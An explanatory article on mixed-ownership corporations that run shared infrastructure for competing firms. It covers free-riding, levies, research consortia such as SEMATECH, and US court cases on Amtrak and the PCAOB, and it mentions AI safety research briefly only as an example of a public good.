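# Mixed-ownership institutions that run shared infrastructure for competing firms

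## What a mixed-ownership institution is

Finland has one main electricity grid, and power producers that compete for the same customers all send their electricity over it. Factories and local distribution companies draw electricity from it. Building a second set of high-voltage lines would be wasteful, so the producers share the grid. Fingrid owns the grid and every significant cross-border connection.

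The Finnish state and private investors own the grid company Fingrid together. Since May 2026 the state has held 59.5 per cent of the shares and a holding company called OP Pohjola Kantaverkko 14.2 per cent, with Finnish insurers and pension insurers holding the rest, according to Fingrid (2026). The Electricity Market Act requires the company to keep its governance and grid operations independent of anyone who produces or sells electricity or gas. A public regulator, the Energy Authority, monitors whether its transmission prices are reasonable. The separation from producers used to be much weaker. Until 2011 Fortum and Pohjolan Voima, two power companies with power stations on the grid, each owned about a quarter of Fingrid, according to Enerdata's *Fortum and PVO sell shares Finnish power network operator*.

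Fingrid is a mixed-ownership institution, meaning a corporation that runs on private capital under rules that government sets. It operates shared infrastructure, a facility or service that several competing firms use and that each would waste money building alone. The government's rules usually begin with a charter, the statute or founding document that fixes an institution's purpose, powers, owners and limits. The United States Congress has issued charters since 1791, though most of them date from after 1900 (Kosar, 2013, *Congressional or Federal Charters*).

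"Mixed ownership" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, government and private parties both hold shares. Fingrid and the British air traffic company NATS qualify, as did the Second Bank of the United States in the early nineteenth century. According to *Reinventing the Government Corporation*, by the legal scholar Froomkin (1995), private holders had 80 per cent of the bank's stock and the federal government had 20 per cent. The President appointed five of the twenty-five directors, and the other shareholders elected the rest. The government's shares did not give it control, and in Froomkin's reading the arrangement left monetary policy with the banks and wealthy citizens who could afford the stock.

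In the loose sense, a mixed-ownership corporation has only private capital, but a statute sets its purpose and who controls it. The Federal Reserve Banks, whose stockholders are commercial banks, fit this description, as did Comsat, the satellite company that Congress created in 1962. Both senses count as mixed ownership here because the designers of either kind of corporation must settle who pays for it and who makes its decisions.

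### The American statutory list

American law has a category with almost the same name, but it is a poor guide to what a mixed-ownership institution is. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 imposed common budget and audit practices on federal corporations. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, defines a "mixed-ownership Government corporation" only by listing ten entries. Four are for farm-credit banks, and three are for bodies that raised or spent money to deal with failed savings institutions. The others are the Federal Home Loan Banks, a lending facility for credit unions, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails.

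The FDIC has no private shareholders, although Congress originally planned for some. The permanent scheme in the 1933 banking statute would have required each insured bank to buy non-voting stock on joining. This is a capital subscription, money that a member must put into an institution's own funds as a condition of membership. The Banking Act of 1935 dropped the requirement, according to the FDIC's history of its first fifty years. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks provided the corporation's initial $289 million, which it had fully repaid by the end of 1948. Its income comes mainly from interest on its Treasury securities and from assessments on banks. Those assessments are a levy, a recurring payment that every firm in a defined group is legally required to make.

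GAO's *Mixed-Ownership Government Corporation* (2005), a glossary entry from the audit office of Congress, defines the term as any corporation that a statute designates as one. Its example is the FDIC, even though banks pay for the FDIC without owning any of it.

The list also does not track changes in who holds the shares. The Home Loan Banks and the farm-credit banks began with some government capital, but by 1973 they had retired the government's stock and ran entirely on private capital, according to the Department of Justice's *Authority of the Federal Financing Bank to Provide Loans* (1990). They are still on the list. The National Consumer Cooperative Bank went through the same change but was removed, because its statute ended its mixed-ownership status the day after it redeemed the government's equity. Fannie Mae, a federally chartered mortgage company with private shareholders, is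 not on the list. The companion list of wholly owned corporations still includes one that ceased to exist in 1996.

The number of government corporations depends on the definition used. GAO's *Government Corporations* (1995) collected earlier counts of 12 from a 1981 study and 47 and 31 from two 1983 studies. GAO's own count was 22, based on asking 58 candidates how they classified themselves. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* counted 17, including only agencies that sell a market-oriented service and aim to cover their costs. In 1981 the National Academy of Public Administration proposed a strict definition of mixed ownership, which the FDIC would not meet. It required both government and private equity, a board that the President and the private stockholders both help to choose, and usually a planned move into private hands.

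Government lawyers met the same difficulty in 1990, when the Treasury wanted to know whether a federal financing bank could lend to the Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress had created to deal with failed savings institutions. The answer depended on whether the United States "owned" the corporation in whole or in part. Stock ownership did little to settle this. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, issues no stock, and the Resolution Trust Corporation had issued a private corporation "capital certificates" that paid no dividends and gave their holder no votes or control over management. The Department of Justice therefore looked at where comparable corporations got their money, how closely the government supervised them, its role in choosing their directors, and whether it stood behind their debts. It concluded that the loan was lawful. An outsider can also learn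 far more about an institution from these questions than from its statutory label.

### Free-riding, public goods and club goods

Competitors who want a common facility can often build one together. One reason they may fail is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. For example, an advertisement that tells people to drink more milk, without naming a brand, helps every dairy farmer, including those who paid nothing towards it. Each farmer would therefore rather the others paid. If enough of them wait for others to pay, the advertisement never runs, although all of them would have gained from it.

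Economists call a benefit a public good when its provider cannot keep anyone out and one person's enjoyment leaves just as much for the next. A club good can also serve many users at once, until it gets crowded, but its provider can shut out people who do not pay. A swimming pool with a turnstile is a club good. A power grid is close to one, since a power station without a connection cannot use the lines.

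Whether an institution provides a club good or a public good affects how it can raise money. The provider of a club good can charge for access, but the provider of a public good can't exclude people who don't pay, so it needs donors, taxpayers or a levy. American farming uses levies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) counts 18 commodity boards, including the National Pork Board, which pay for research and for advertising that promotes a product without naming a brand. The boards collect assessments at rates approved by the Secretary of Agriculture, and producers find it hard to withdraw or refuse to pay. Under a 1996 statute, a board has seven years from the start of assessments to win a new vote among those who pay them. Small farmers with speciality products have sued, arguing that the fees forced them to pay for speech, and a few have won.

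Many services provide some benefits that can be withheld from outsiders and some that can't. Deposit insurance protects the customers of insured banks, and an insurer can refuse to cover a bank. But if the insurance stops a panic from spreading, uninsured banks benefit too.

Free-riding is also only one reason for sharing infrastructure. Fingrid can bill whoever connects to its lines, so non-payment is a smaller problem than the power that the owner of a single grid has over everyone who needs it. That power explains why keeping electricity producers out of Fingrid's decisions is so important in Finnish law.

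### How the form differs from its neighbours

A mixed-ownership corporation is one of several ways to run shared infrastructure. The alternatives include a government agency, a cooperative owned by its users, and a voluntary consortium, in which firms sign an agreement and split the cost. Another is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, such as FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. A self-regulatory organisation usually answers to a supervising agency, the public body that approves an institution's rules, prices or conduct. The table gives the typical case for each form, but real institutions often differ from it.

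| Form | Who owns it | Who pays | Who sets the rules | Can a firm refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-ownership institution | Private holders, alone or with the government; a few have no shareholders | Investors or members supply capital; users pay fees or levies | Government, through the charter and usually a supervising agency; the board decides the rest | Depends on the charter |
| Government agency | The government | Mostly taxpayers | The legislature and the executive | There is nothing to join; the law binds whomever it names |
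| Voluntary consortium | The member firms | The member firms | The members, by agreement | Yes |
| User-owned cooperative | Its users | Its users, through capital and charges | The members, through a board they elect | Usually, but the firm then goes without the service |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Usually nobody; it is a non-profit membership body | The member firms, through fees | The organisation, with a supervising agency's approval | Rarely, if it wants to stay in the business |

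The last column is relevant to free-riding. A voluntary consortium can fund a club good, because firms that stay out get nothing, but it has difficulty funding a public good, because firms can benefit without paying the subscription. A charter can prevent this by making payment compulsory, which private firms have no power to do to one another.

The rows overlap. The Federal Home Loan Banks, for example, are on the statutory list of mixed-ownership corporations, but they are also cooperatives, owned by the institutions that borrow from them. The Congressional Research Service also classifies them as government-sponsored enterprises, which are federally chartered lenders whose private owners elect most of the board.

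### The case for and against hybrids

The Congressional Research Service calls an organisation "quasi government" if law or general practice has given it some legal characteristics of both the public and private sectors. It counts hundreds of such organisations around the federal government and says nobody has studied their scope and consequences extensively. Supporters and critics of them therefore argue largely from principle and well-known cases.

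Supporters of hybrids believe that public and private management are much the same job, and they judge an organisation by its results. A hybrid can hire, pay and buy without following most of the rules that bind an agency. If it earns fees or raises private capital, it also does not have to wait for Congress to fund it each year. In GAO's survey of 22 corporations, 15 reported full or partial exemption from the federal purchasing statute and 14 from federal pay rates. Most were still open to some public scrutiny, since 17 said that the Freedom of Information Act applied to them. GAO did not check the answers or examine whether the exemptions improved performance.

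Politicians also like the form for less high-minded reasons. It lets them avoid creating another "bureaucracy" and get a favoured programme around limits on staff and pay. Froomkin names four motives for creating federal corporations: efficiency, political insulation, subsidy and subterfuge. By subterfuge he means borrowing through a corporation whose debts stay out of the official deficit.

Critics of hybrids argue from public law that government managers exist to carry out the statutes Congress passes, and that accountability should win when it conflicts with efficiency. On this view, a hybrid tends to serve a small constituency at the expense of the public. The usual word for this is capture, the steering of an institution toward the interests of the firms it is meant to serve or check evenly. Froomkin asks, "How better to capture an agency than to own it?" Ordinary oversight may not catch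 the problem. The Congressional Research Service observes that Congress gives these corporations comparatively little attention until a political or financial threat appears, partly because they cost the budget so little.

The critics' best argument is that taxpayers may have to cover an institution's losses while its shareholders and managers keep the gains. Investors may believe that the government would rescue the institution even though no law requires it to. This belief, called an implicit guarantee, lets the institution borrow cheaply and grow fast. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together held $136 billion of mortgages in 1990 and $1.6 trillion in 2003. The government took control of both in September 2008, and by 2011 the Treasury had put in $150 billion.

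That argument is much weaker against an institution that borrows little and has no shareholders pressing for growth. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 as a private non-profit corporation to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's five members, can remove them for good cause and must approve its rules, so it would be hard to call the board unaccountable. But the members' pay troubled observers. At their first meeting, in January 2003, they voted themselves salaries of $452,000 a year, $52,000 more than the President earned. Supporters of hybrids would reply that the ability to offer competitive pay is one reason to use a hybrid.

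Formal supervision can also have little effect. The Secretary of Agriculture approves the commodity boards' budgets and plans, but critics still accused the boards of lax accounting, inappropriate spending and lavish entertainment. A departmental task force responded in 1999 with 21 recommendations, and the Secretary endorsed them all. Twelve years later, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the department had carried them out.

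## Testing whether free-riding is the obstacle

Before creating a corporation with compulsory charges, a designer should find out whether the firms would build the facility unaided. If so, a charter adds cost and delay for little gain. Otherwise, the designer needs to know why the firms won't build it, because a levy can overcome free-riding but doesn't address a firm's fear of exposing its secrets.

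### A facility with a fixed cost

Suppose a testing laboratory costs $100 million a year to run and is worth $30 million a year to each of five competing firms. Together the firms would gain $150 million a year, which is more than the laboratory costs. But no firm will fund it alone, because it would pay $100 million for a benefit of $30 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars a year, what happens when several firms split the cost equally.

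| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | −3.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | (none left) |

Suppose all five agree to pay. Any one of them can then drop out, and the other four will carry on because they still gain $5 million each. The firm that leaves increases its gain from $10 million to $30 million. But a second firm has no reason to follow, because the remaining three would then face a bill of $33.3 million each and would close the laboratory, and the second firm would lose its $5 million gain.

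So the laboratory can be built even if one firm free-rides. When four firms pay and the fifth doesn't, no firm can do better by changing its decision alone. But every firm wants to be the fifth, and an offer to pay achieves nothing unless three others also offer. All five may therefore wait, leaving the laboratory unbuilt.

American cable television companies paid a voluntary charge of two cents per subscriber per month to a research organisation called CableLabs, according to Romer's *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (1993). The companies that paid served 85 per cent of American cable subscribers. Romer took this as a sign that industries want more joint research than sceptics suppose. It also shows that an industry can sometimes fund joint research without a law requiring every company to contribute.

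A levy on all five firms would cost each of them $20 million. If four firms would have built the laboratory anyway, the levy creates no new wealth, because the five firms' combined gain is $50 million either way. It makes the fifth firm $20 million worse off and each of the other four $5 million better off. A levy is much more valuable if the firms would otherwise have kept waiting for one another.

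Excluding firms that don't pay also gets the fifth firm to join. It can no longer benefit from the laboratory for free, so it will pay $20 million for a benefit of $30 million. No levy is needed as long as the operator can keep outsiders from benefiting.

### A service that firms can buy in any amount

The laboratory either exists or doesn't, but firms can fund more or less of other services, such as research. Suppose each dollar a firm spends on research returns 30 cents to each of the five firms, including itself. The group receives $1.50, but the firm that spent the dollar gets back only 30 cents. This is true however much the others spend, so each firm's best choice is to pay nothing.

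Free-riding is harder to solve here because no single payment decides whether the service exists. Suppose each of five firms has $10 million. If all five spend it, each receives $15 million in benefits. If none does, each keeps its $10 million. Four firms could agree to spend their money without the fifth and receive $12 million each, which is still more than they would have if no one spent. But a firm that broke the deal would keep its own $10 million and receive another $9 million in benefits from the other three firms' spending, so the deal needs someone to enforce it.

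Romer cites studies that put society's rate of return on research at around 30 to 50 per cent, significantly more than the return to the firms that pay for it. Part of that gap comes from benefits to other firms.

### Remedies in economic theory

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the size of a group affects whether it can provide itself with a shared benefit. In a small group, one member may want the benefit so much that it will pay for it even if the others don't. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) uses Olson's term "privileged group" for such a group. If the laboratory were worth $120 million to one of the five firms, that firm would build it alone. Free-riding was not a problem for Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone system, for a similar reason. The local telephone companies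 each paid a few per cent of their revenue towards it, and AT&T controlled the vast majority of them.

Olson thought larger groups need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. For example, a trade association's lobbying may help firms that never joined it, as Nash points out in a chapter on trade-association codes. The association can offer technical advice or cheap insurance to members only. Firms then join for the advice, and their dues also pay for the lobbying. But a consultant who does no lobbying can sell the same advice for less, which weakens this method.

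James Buchanan's theory of club goods, also from 1965, is about how many members a club should have. The members split its costs and decide how many others to admit. Each newcomer reduces everyone's share of the cost but may add to the crowding, so the club should stop growing when the added crowding would outweigh the savings for existing members. With no crowding, the laboratory's owners would admit all five firms. But suppose a fifth user caused delays that cut the laboratory's value to $24.5 million per firm. Each of the first four would then gain $4.5 million with the fifth firm and $5 million without it, so they would keep it out, even though total gains would be $22.5 million with five members and only $20 million with four.

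Excluding firms from using knowledge is also wasteful, because it saves nothing. Romer therefore treated research and infrastructure differently. He thought most infrastructure was at best a club good, which localities or private firms could fund without a national programme, and that government was needed mainly to help acquire land. For research that benefits a whole industry, he wanted funding from a levy that the industry would vote to impose on itself.

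Firms that wanted such a levy would first petition the Secretary of Commerce, who would hold a hearing on whether the need was genuine. The industry would then vote, with votes counted by number of firms, by sales or by some combination. If enough firms agreed, every firm would have to pay, up to a limit of about 2 per cent of its sales. Each firm would choose which of several non-profit investment boards to pay, and a firm that disliked them all could start its own. None of the money would go to the government. The boards would have to make their activities public and could not spend the money on lobbying or pass it back to the firms. The industry could later vote to abolish the levy.

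The levy in this plan stops free-riding, and the choice of boards is meant to keep them from becoming complacent about a guaranteed income. Romer's closest precedent was a 1937 law that lets American farmers vote for a levy on their own crop, typically by a two-thirds majority of growers or of output. But the farmers' money goes to a single board, so the precedent does not show whether competition between boards would work. Competition is also better suited to research than to a large facility, because if the five firms divided their $100 million between two boards, neither board could afford the laboratory.

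Romer thought the biggest risk was that established firms would use a levy to protect themselves from new ones. The steelworkers' union had proposed a charge of $5 on every ton of steel to cover pension and health costs at the large, older producers, so newer and more efficient mills would have helped pay their rivals' costs. Romer's main safeguard was a firm's right to send its money to a different board, but this would not help a small firm that objected to paying any levy.

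### Whether people will agree to bind themselves

In the laboratory example, four firms pay and tolerate a fifth that does not. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people behave this way. The researchers recruited 164 people in Amsterdam and put them in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 points and could put some of them into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot paid 0.4 points to every member, so contributing cost the contributor money but made the group as a whole richer.

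Some groups could also form an organisation before contributing. Each player first said whether they wanted to join. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to go ahead, which required all of them to agree. Members had to contribute all 20 of their points and split a running cost of 2 points. Outsiders could contribute any amount.

If nobody contributed, everyone would finish with 20 points. In an organisation of three, each member would finish with 23.3 points, and an outsider who contributed nothing would finish with 44. Three players who cared only about their own points should therefore form an organisation without the fourth. Kosfeld and colleagues proved that this is one stable outcome of the game, but that having no organisation is always another.

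When exactly three players volunteered, they mostly refused to go ahead without the fourth, forming the organisation only 23 per cent of the time. When all four volunteered, they formed it 69 per cent of the time overall and 94 per cent of the time in the last five rounds. Of the 95 organisations that formed in this version, 79 included all four players.

The option of forming an organisation still more than doubled average contributions, from 5.0 points in groups without it to 10.6 in groups with it. Without the option, contributions fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last.

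The benefit was less clear in a second version, where each point in the pot gave everyone 0.65 points. Contributions averaged 14.1 points with the option to organise and 12.4 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In rounds when groups with the option failed to form an organisation, they contributed 8.5 points on average. A failed attempt to organise may leave people less willing to contribute than if they had never tried, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

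If firms behave like these players, four of them may refuse to build a laboratory that would gain each of them $5 million, because the fifth would gain $30 million without contributing. A levy would then share the cost fairly, and it might also be necessary for the laboratory to be built at all. Managers may be more willing to accept an unfair deal than people playing for about €24, because they must answer to their firms' owners for money they turn down. But the fifth firm could use its $30 million to take customers from the other four, so even a manager who cares only about profit has a reason to refuse.

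### Members who join but do little

In this experiment, members could not break their promise to contribute. Industry associations often cannot hold their members to such promises, and the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can go wrong.

Chemical companies had a good reason to act together in the 1980s. A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Because each company's reputation depended partly on how its rivals behaved, a better reputation for the industry would benefit even companies that had done nothing to earn it.

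The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices but left companies to set their own targets for reducing pollution. Companies also assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check their answers. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the association INPO makes assessments and has twice shown them to the government regulator. A member of the chemical association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

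In a 2000 study, King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. The records covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and polluted more than others in their sector. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

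The companies in Responsible Care had all joined, so a levy or compulsory membership would not have solved this problem, which was that a member could enjoy the programme's good name without doing the expensive work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists two other problems alongside free-riding. They are adverse selection, where poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, where members make less effort because membership protects them from criticism. Both are easier to prevent if somebody outside the company checks its performance and can penalise it. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

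King and Lenox's comparison may understate what the programme achieved. Under two of the codes, members were supposed to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. If that training worked, some non-members would have become cleaner too, and the gap between the two groups would have shrunk. The codes also covered preparation for accidents, which are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance.

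By 2002 the industry had tightened its rules, replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

### Research that firms were duplicating

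Firms may also fail to share a facility because nobody has organised one. In that case they need help getting started more than they need a levy or a permanent subsidy. The American chip consortium SEMATECH is a useful test because economists have tried to measure its effect on members' research spending.

Fourteen leading American chip makers formed SEMATECH in 1987, when they were worried about losing market share. The federal government contributed $100 million a year, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). Romer put the government's share at half, which implies that the members' dues came to a similar amount. SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing methods that its members would share. It later concentrated on improving the equipment they bought from suppliers, where competitors have less to hide from one another because any of them can buy the same machines.

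The usual argument for the subsidy was that chip research helps a company's rivals, so companies do too little of it. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, found some support for this. They estimated that most knowledge about chip production stays inside the firm that acquires it, but that a significant fraction spreads to other firms.

In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, the working-paper version of their study of SEMATECH, Irwin and Klenow describe two possible effects of membership. The consortium might commit its members to research that also helped their rivals, in which case their research spending should rise. Or it might let them share work that each would otherwise have done separately, in which case their spending should fall. Only the first effect would help to justify a subsidy, because firms already have a reason to pay for shared work that saves them money.

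Using data on American chip firms from 1971 to 1993, Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH members spent slightly less on research as a share of their sales. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant, and says Irwin and Klenow took it to mean that the consortium had mainly reduced duplication. If they were right, free-riding was not the main obstacle to these firms working together. This mattered for policy because, as Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) reported, federal support was due to expire at the end of 1992 and there was a campaign to extend it for five years.

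But lower spending doesn't rule out an increase in research that also helped rivals. A member that cut $10 million of duplicated work and added $5 million of such research would still spend less in total. The members had also chosen to join, so they may have differed from other chip makers in ways that affected their spending.

Romer had a more general objection to research consortia. To get firms to pay dues, a consortium has to give its members something that outsiders don't get, but research does the most good when everyone can use it. He thought SEMATECH had compromised by giving insiders some advantages, with federal money making membership more attractive.

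### Obstacles that look like free-riding

A firm may refuse to pay for reasons other than free-riding. It may doubt that the others will keep their promises, or fear that a rival will learn its secrets. Its lawyers may have warned it about working with competitors. It may want the facility to use a different technical standard. Or the facility may be worth less to the firm than its share of the cost.

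A designer can begin to tell these reasons apart by changing the offer and seeing how the firm responds. The table lists the response each reason would normally produce.

| Why the firm won't pay | Would it use the facility for free? | Would it pay if the others already had? | Would it pay if non-payers were shut out? | What could bring it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Yes | No | Yes | A levy, or shutting out non-payers |
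| Distrust of the other firms | Yes | Yes | Only if it was sure the others would pay | Binding commitments |
| The facility is worth little to it | Yes | No | No | A lower fee |
| Secrecy | No | No | No | Control over who sees its information |
| Legal risk | No | No | No | Legal clearance |
| Disagreement over standards | Usually not | No | No | A different standard, or a second facility |

Free access is the best first offer, and a short pilot is a cheap way to make it. If a firm turns down free access, something other than cost is keeping it away, and a levy would make it pay for infrastructure it doesn't intend to use. To find out whether the reason is secrecy, legal risk or the choice of standard, the designer has to address them one at a time. For example, if the firm joins as soon as a regulator confirms that joining is legal, legal risk was probably the obstacle.

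Firms' behavior in a pilot is better evidence than their statements in a consultation. A firm that is waiting for its rivals to pay has little reason to admit it, and can cite legal advice as a more respectable reason for refusing. Others may also accuse a firm of free-riding when it sincerely objects because it would gain little from the laboratory. For example, if the laboratory is worth only $10 million to a firm, a $20 million levy would leave that firm $10 million worse off.

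If distrust is the obstacle, the designer can offer each firm a contract that takes effect only when all the others have signed. This protects a firm from being the only one to pay. It also prevents free-riding, since a firm that refuses to sign gets no laboratory. But any one firm can then block the project, including one that would lose little if the laboratory never opened. Requiring only four signatures out of five would remove that veto, but each firm would again be tempted to let the other four pay.

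Several of these obstacles can exist in the same industry. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies may spend too little on AI safety because the benefits reach everyone while the company bears the cost. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likewise finds that safety research greatly benefits rivals of the company that pays for it. But Trout also lists overconfident founders and a race for market share among the problems at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A levy could pay for safety research that all the developers share, but it would not make any of them less eager to release a model before its rivals do.

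## Choosing the legal form and the public powers

If free-riding is the obstacle to a shared facility, the designer must choose the corporation's legal form and public powers. The designer can ask Congress for a special statute or use ordinary company law, allow or forbid profits, and make membership voluntary or compulsory. These choices depend on what the corporation may do to a firm that objects. American courts put few limits on a corporation that serves willing customers but strict limits on one that regulates its rivals. These limits come from the United States Constitution, and other countries set different ones.

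### Special statute or ordinary incorporation

Competing firms can register a non-profit corporation under state law without Congress's permission, and give it whatever money, staff and rules they agree on. But they can't give it power over a firm that hasn't agreed. The corporation needs a statute to charge a compulsory levy, make membership compulsory or punish outsiders.

Government officials have less freedom than firms to create corporations. Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency may create or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it. Congress adopted that rule in 1945, after officials had been creating corporations almost at will. According to the Supreme Court in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Secretary of the Treasury had organised a wartime housing corporation under Maryland law without clear authority from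 Congress. By 1945 the federal government had 58 corporations with assets of $29.6 billion.

A designer can also combine the two routes. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, is a company under the District of Columbia's ordinary business law, but a special 1970 statute overrides that law on matters such as how directors are chosen.

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, is an ordinary Delaware non-profit that Congress never chartered by name. It is registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under a 1938 statute open to any association of brokers whose rules and structure meet certain conditions. The SEC can suspend or revoke the registration. The statute allows a second association, much as Romer wanted competing investment boards, but FINRA is the only general association of brokers on the register.

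### When a corporation counts as part of the government

The 1970 statute declared that Amtrak would not be a government agency. In November 1992, the artist Michael Lebron rented a huge billboard in New York's Penn Station under a contract that let Amtrak approve the advertisement. Amtrak rejected it because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government but not against private companies. Amtrak replied that the statute made it private.

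The Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one. Congress's label determines whether Amtrak must follow ordinary statutes, such as the one on administrative procedure, and can remove the government's usual immunity from lawsuits. But it does not determine whether the Constitution applies. Otherwise, Justice Scalia wrote, Louisiana could bring back segregated trains by running them through a state-owned company.

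Under *Lebron*, a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law to pursue governmental objectives and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met these conditions, with the President appointing six of its nine directors. Comsat, a satellite company also created under a special statute, did not, because the President appointed only three of its fifteen. Temporary control, as when the government receives shares in a failing company, isn't enough. A designer can therefore largely choose a corporation's constitutional status by deciding who appoints its directors.

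Although Lebron won this point, an appeals court later ruled that Amtrak could keep political advertising off the billboard, because the policy was reasonable and did not favour any viewpoint. Constitutional status gives outsiders grounds to challenge a decision, but they may still lose.

The table compares an ordinary agency with Amtrak, FINRA and the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

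| Body | Does the Constitution bind it? | Can people sue it? | Are its staff federal employees? | Are its records public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Yes | Only where Congress allows it | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Amtrak | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with exceptions, in any year when it receives a federal subsidy |
| PCAOB | Yes | Yes, though its investigators have immunity | No | The Freedom of Information Act does not cover it |
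| FINRA | Appeals courts have generally said no | Yes, but not for damages over its regulatory decisions | No | The Freedom of Information Act does not cover it |

A corporation may gain from being private. For example, FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to answer its questions, and the broker cannot invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination because that right applies only against the government. The Congressional Research Service observes that hybrid bodies may claim to be public or private depending on which suits their interests. Amtrak called itself private when Lebron sued it. Twenty years later, government lawyers defended one of its powers partly by arguing that Amtrak was public.

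Congress has usually been careful about giving private owners both control and public power. Under a 1990 definition that the Congressional Research Service quotes, a government-sponsored enterprise like Fannie Mae does not use powers reserved to the government, such as taxing or regulating interstate commerce.

### Appointing and removing the people in charge

If a corporation counts as part of the government and uses significant public power, the Constitution restricts who may choose its leaders. The President must appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the head of a department appoint officials who work under supervision.

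The PCAOB's founders tried to protect its members from politics by letting the SEC remove them only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the parties and the Supreme Court assumed that the President could also remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court ruled five to four that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the board's structure in place. The SEC may now dismiss members at will, and it dismissed the chairman in June 2021.

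Both sides in that case accepted that the PCAOB was part of the government, even though Congress had created it as a private non-profit. A designer who wants independent directors therefore faces a trade-off, because making the corporation governmental strengthens its claim to use public powers but may remove its directors' protection from dismissal. Small formalities can also matter. When Amtrak returned to the Supreme Court in 2015, freight railways complained that its directors took no oath of office, and Justice Alito noted that the government had not replied.

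### Profit and power over competitors

Freight railways own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and since 1973 they have had to give its trains priority. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a government agency, to write performance standards together. If they could not agree, either could ask for an arbitrator whose decision would bind them both.

Their standards, issued in 2010, required trains to be on time 80 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the route and year. They also limited the delays a freight railway could cause to 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles. Amtrak's own conductors decided who had caused each delay. If Amtrak's trains ran late for long enough, another agency could investigate and order a freight railway to pay Amtrak damages.

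The freight railways sued, and in 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) struck down the arrangement because it considered Amtrak private. The Supreme Court set aside that ruling in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), finding that Amtrak was governmental. The Secretary of Transportation held most of Amtrak's common stock and all of its preferred stock. The President appointed seven of the nine directors, and the Secretary was another. Congress required Amtrak to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida, and had given it more than $41 billion in 43 years.

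When the case returned, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the standards despite Amtrak's public status. The court held in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016) that giving a self-interested body power to regulate its competitors denies those competitors due process of law. Amtrak competes with the freight railways for track, though not for passengers. Amtrak also had a statutory duty to maximise its revenue, and its executives could earn more in years when it needed no federal aid.

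The government replied that Amtrak had many public duties besides making money. The court answered that ordinary companies must also obey laws that reduce their profits, and that none of Amtrak's public duties stopped it from seeking profit when it wrote the standards. The court's answer is convincing here because Amtrak could collect damages when a freight railway broke those standards.

The Federal Railroad Administration's involvement did not solve the problem either, because the agency had only an equal say and an arbitrator could side with Amtrak against it. The D.C. Circuit fixed this in a second decision, *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), by removing the arbitration clause and keeping the rest. Amtrak could still help write standards, but they could take effect only if a neutral agency approved them. The agency published new standards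 in 2020.

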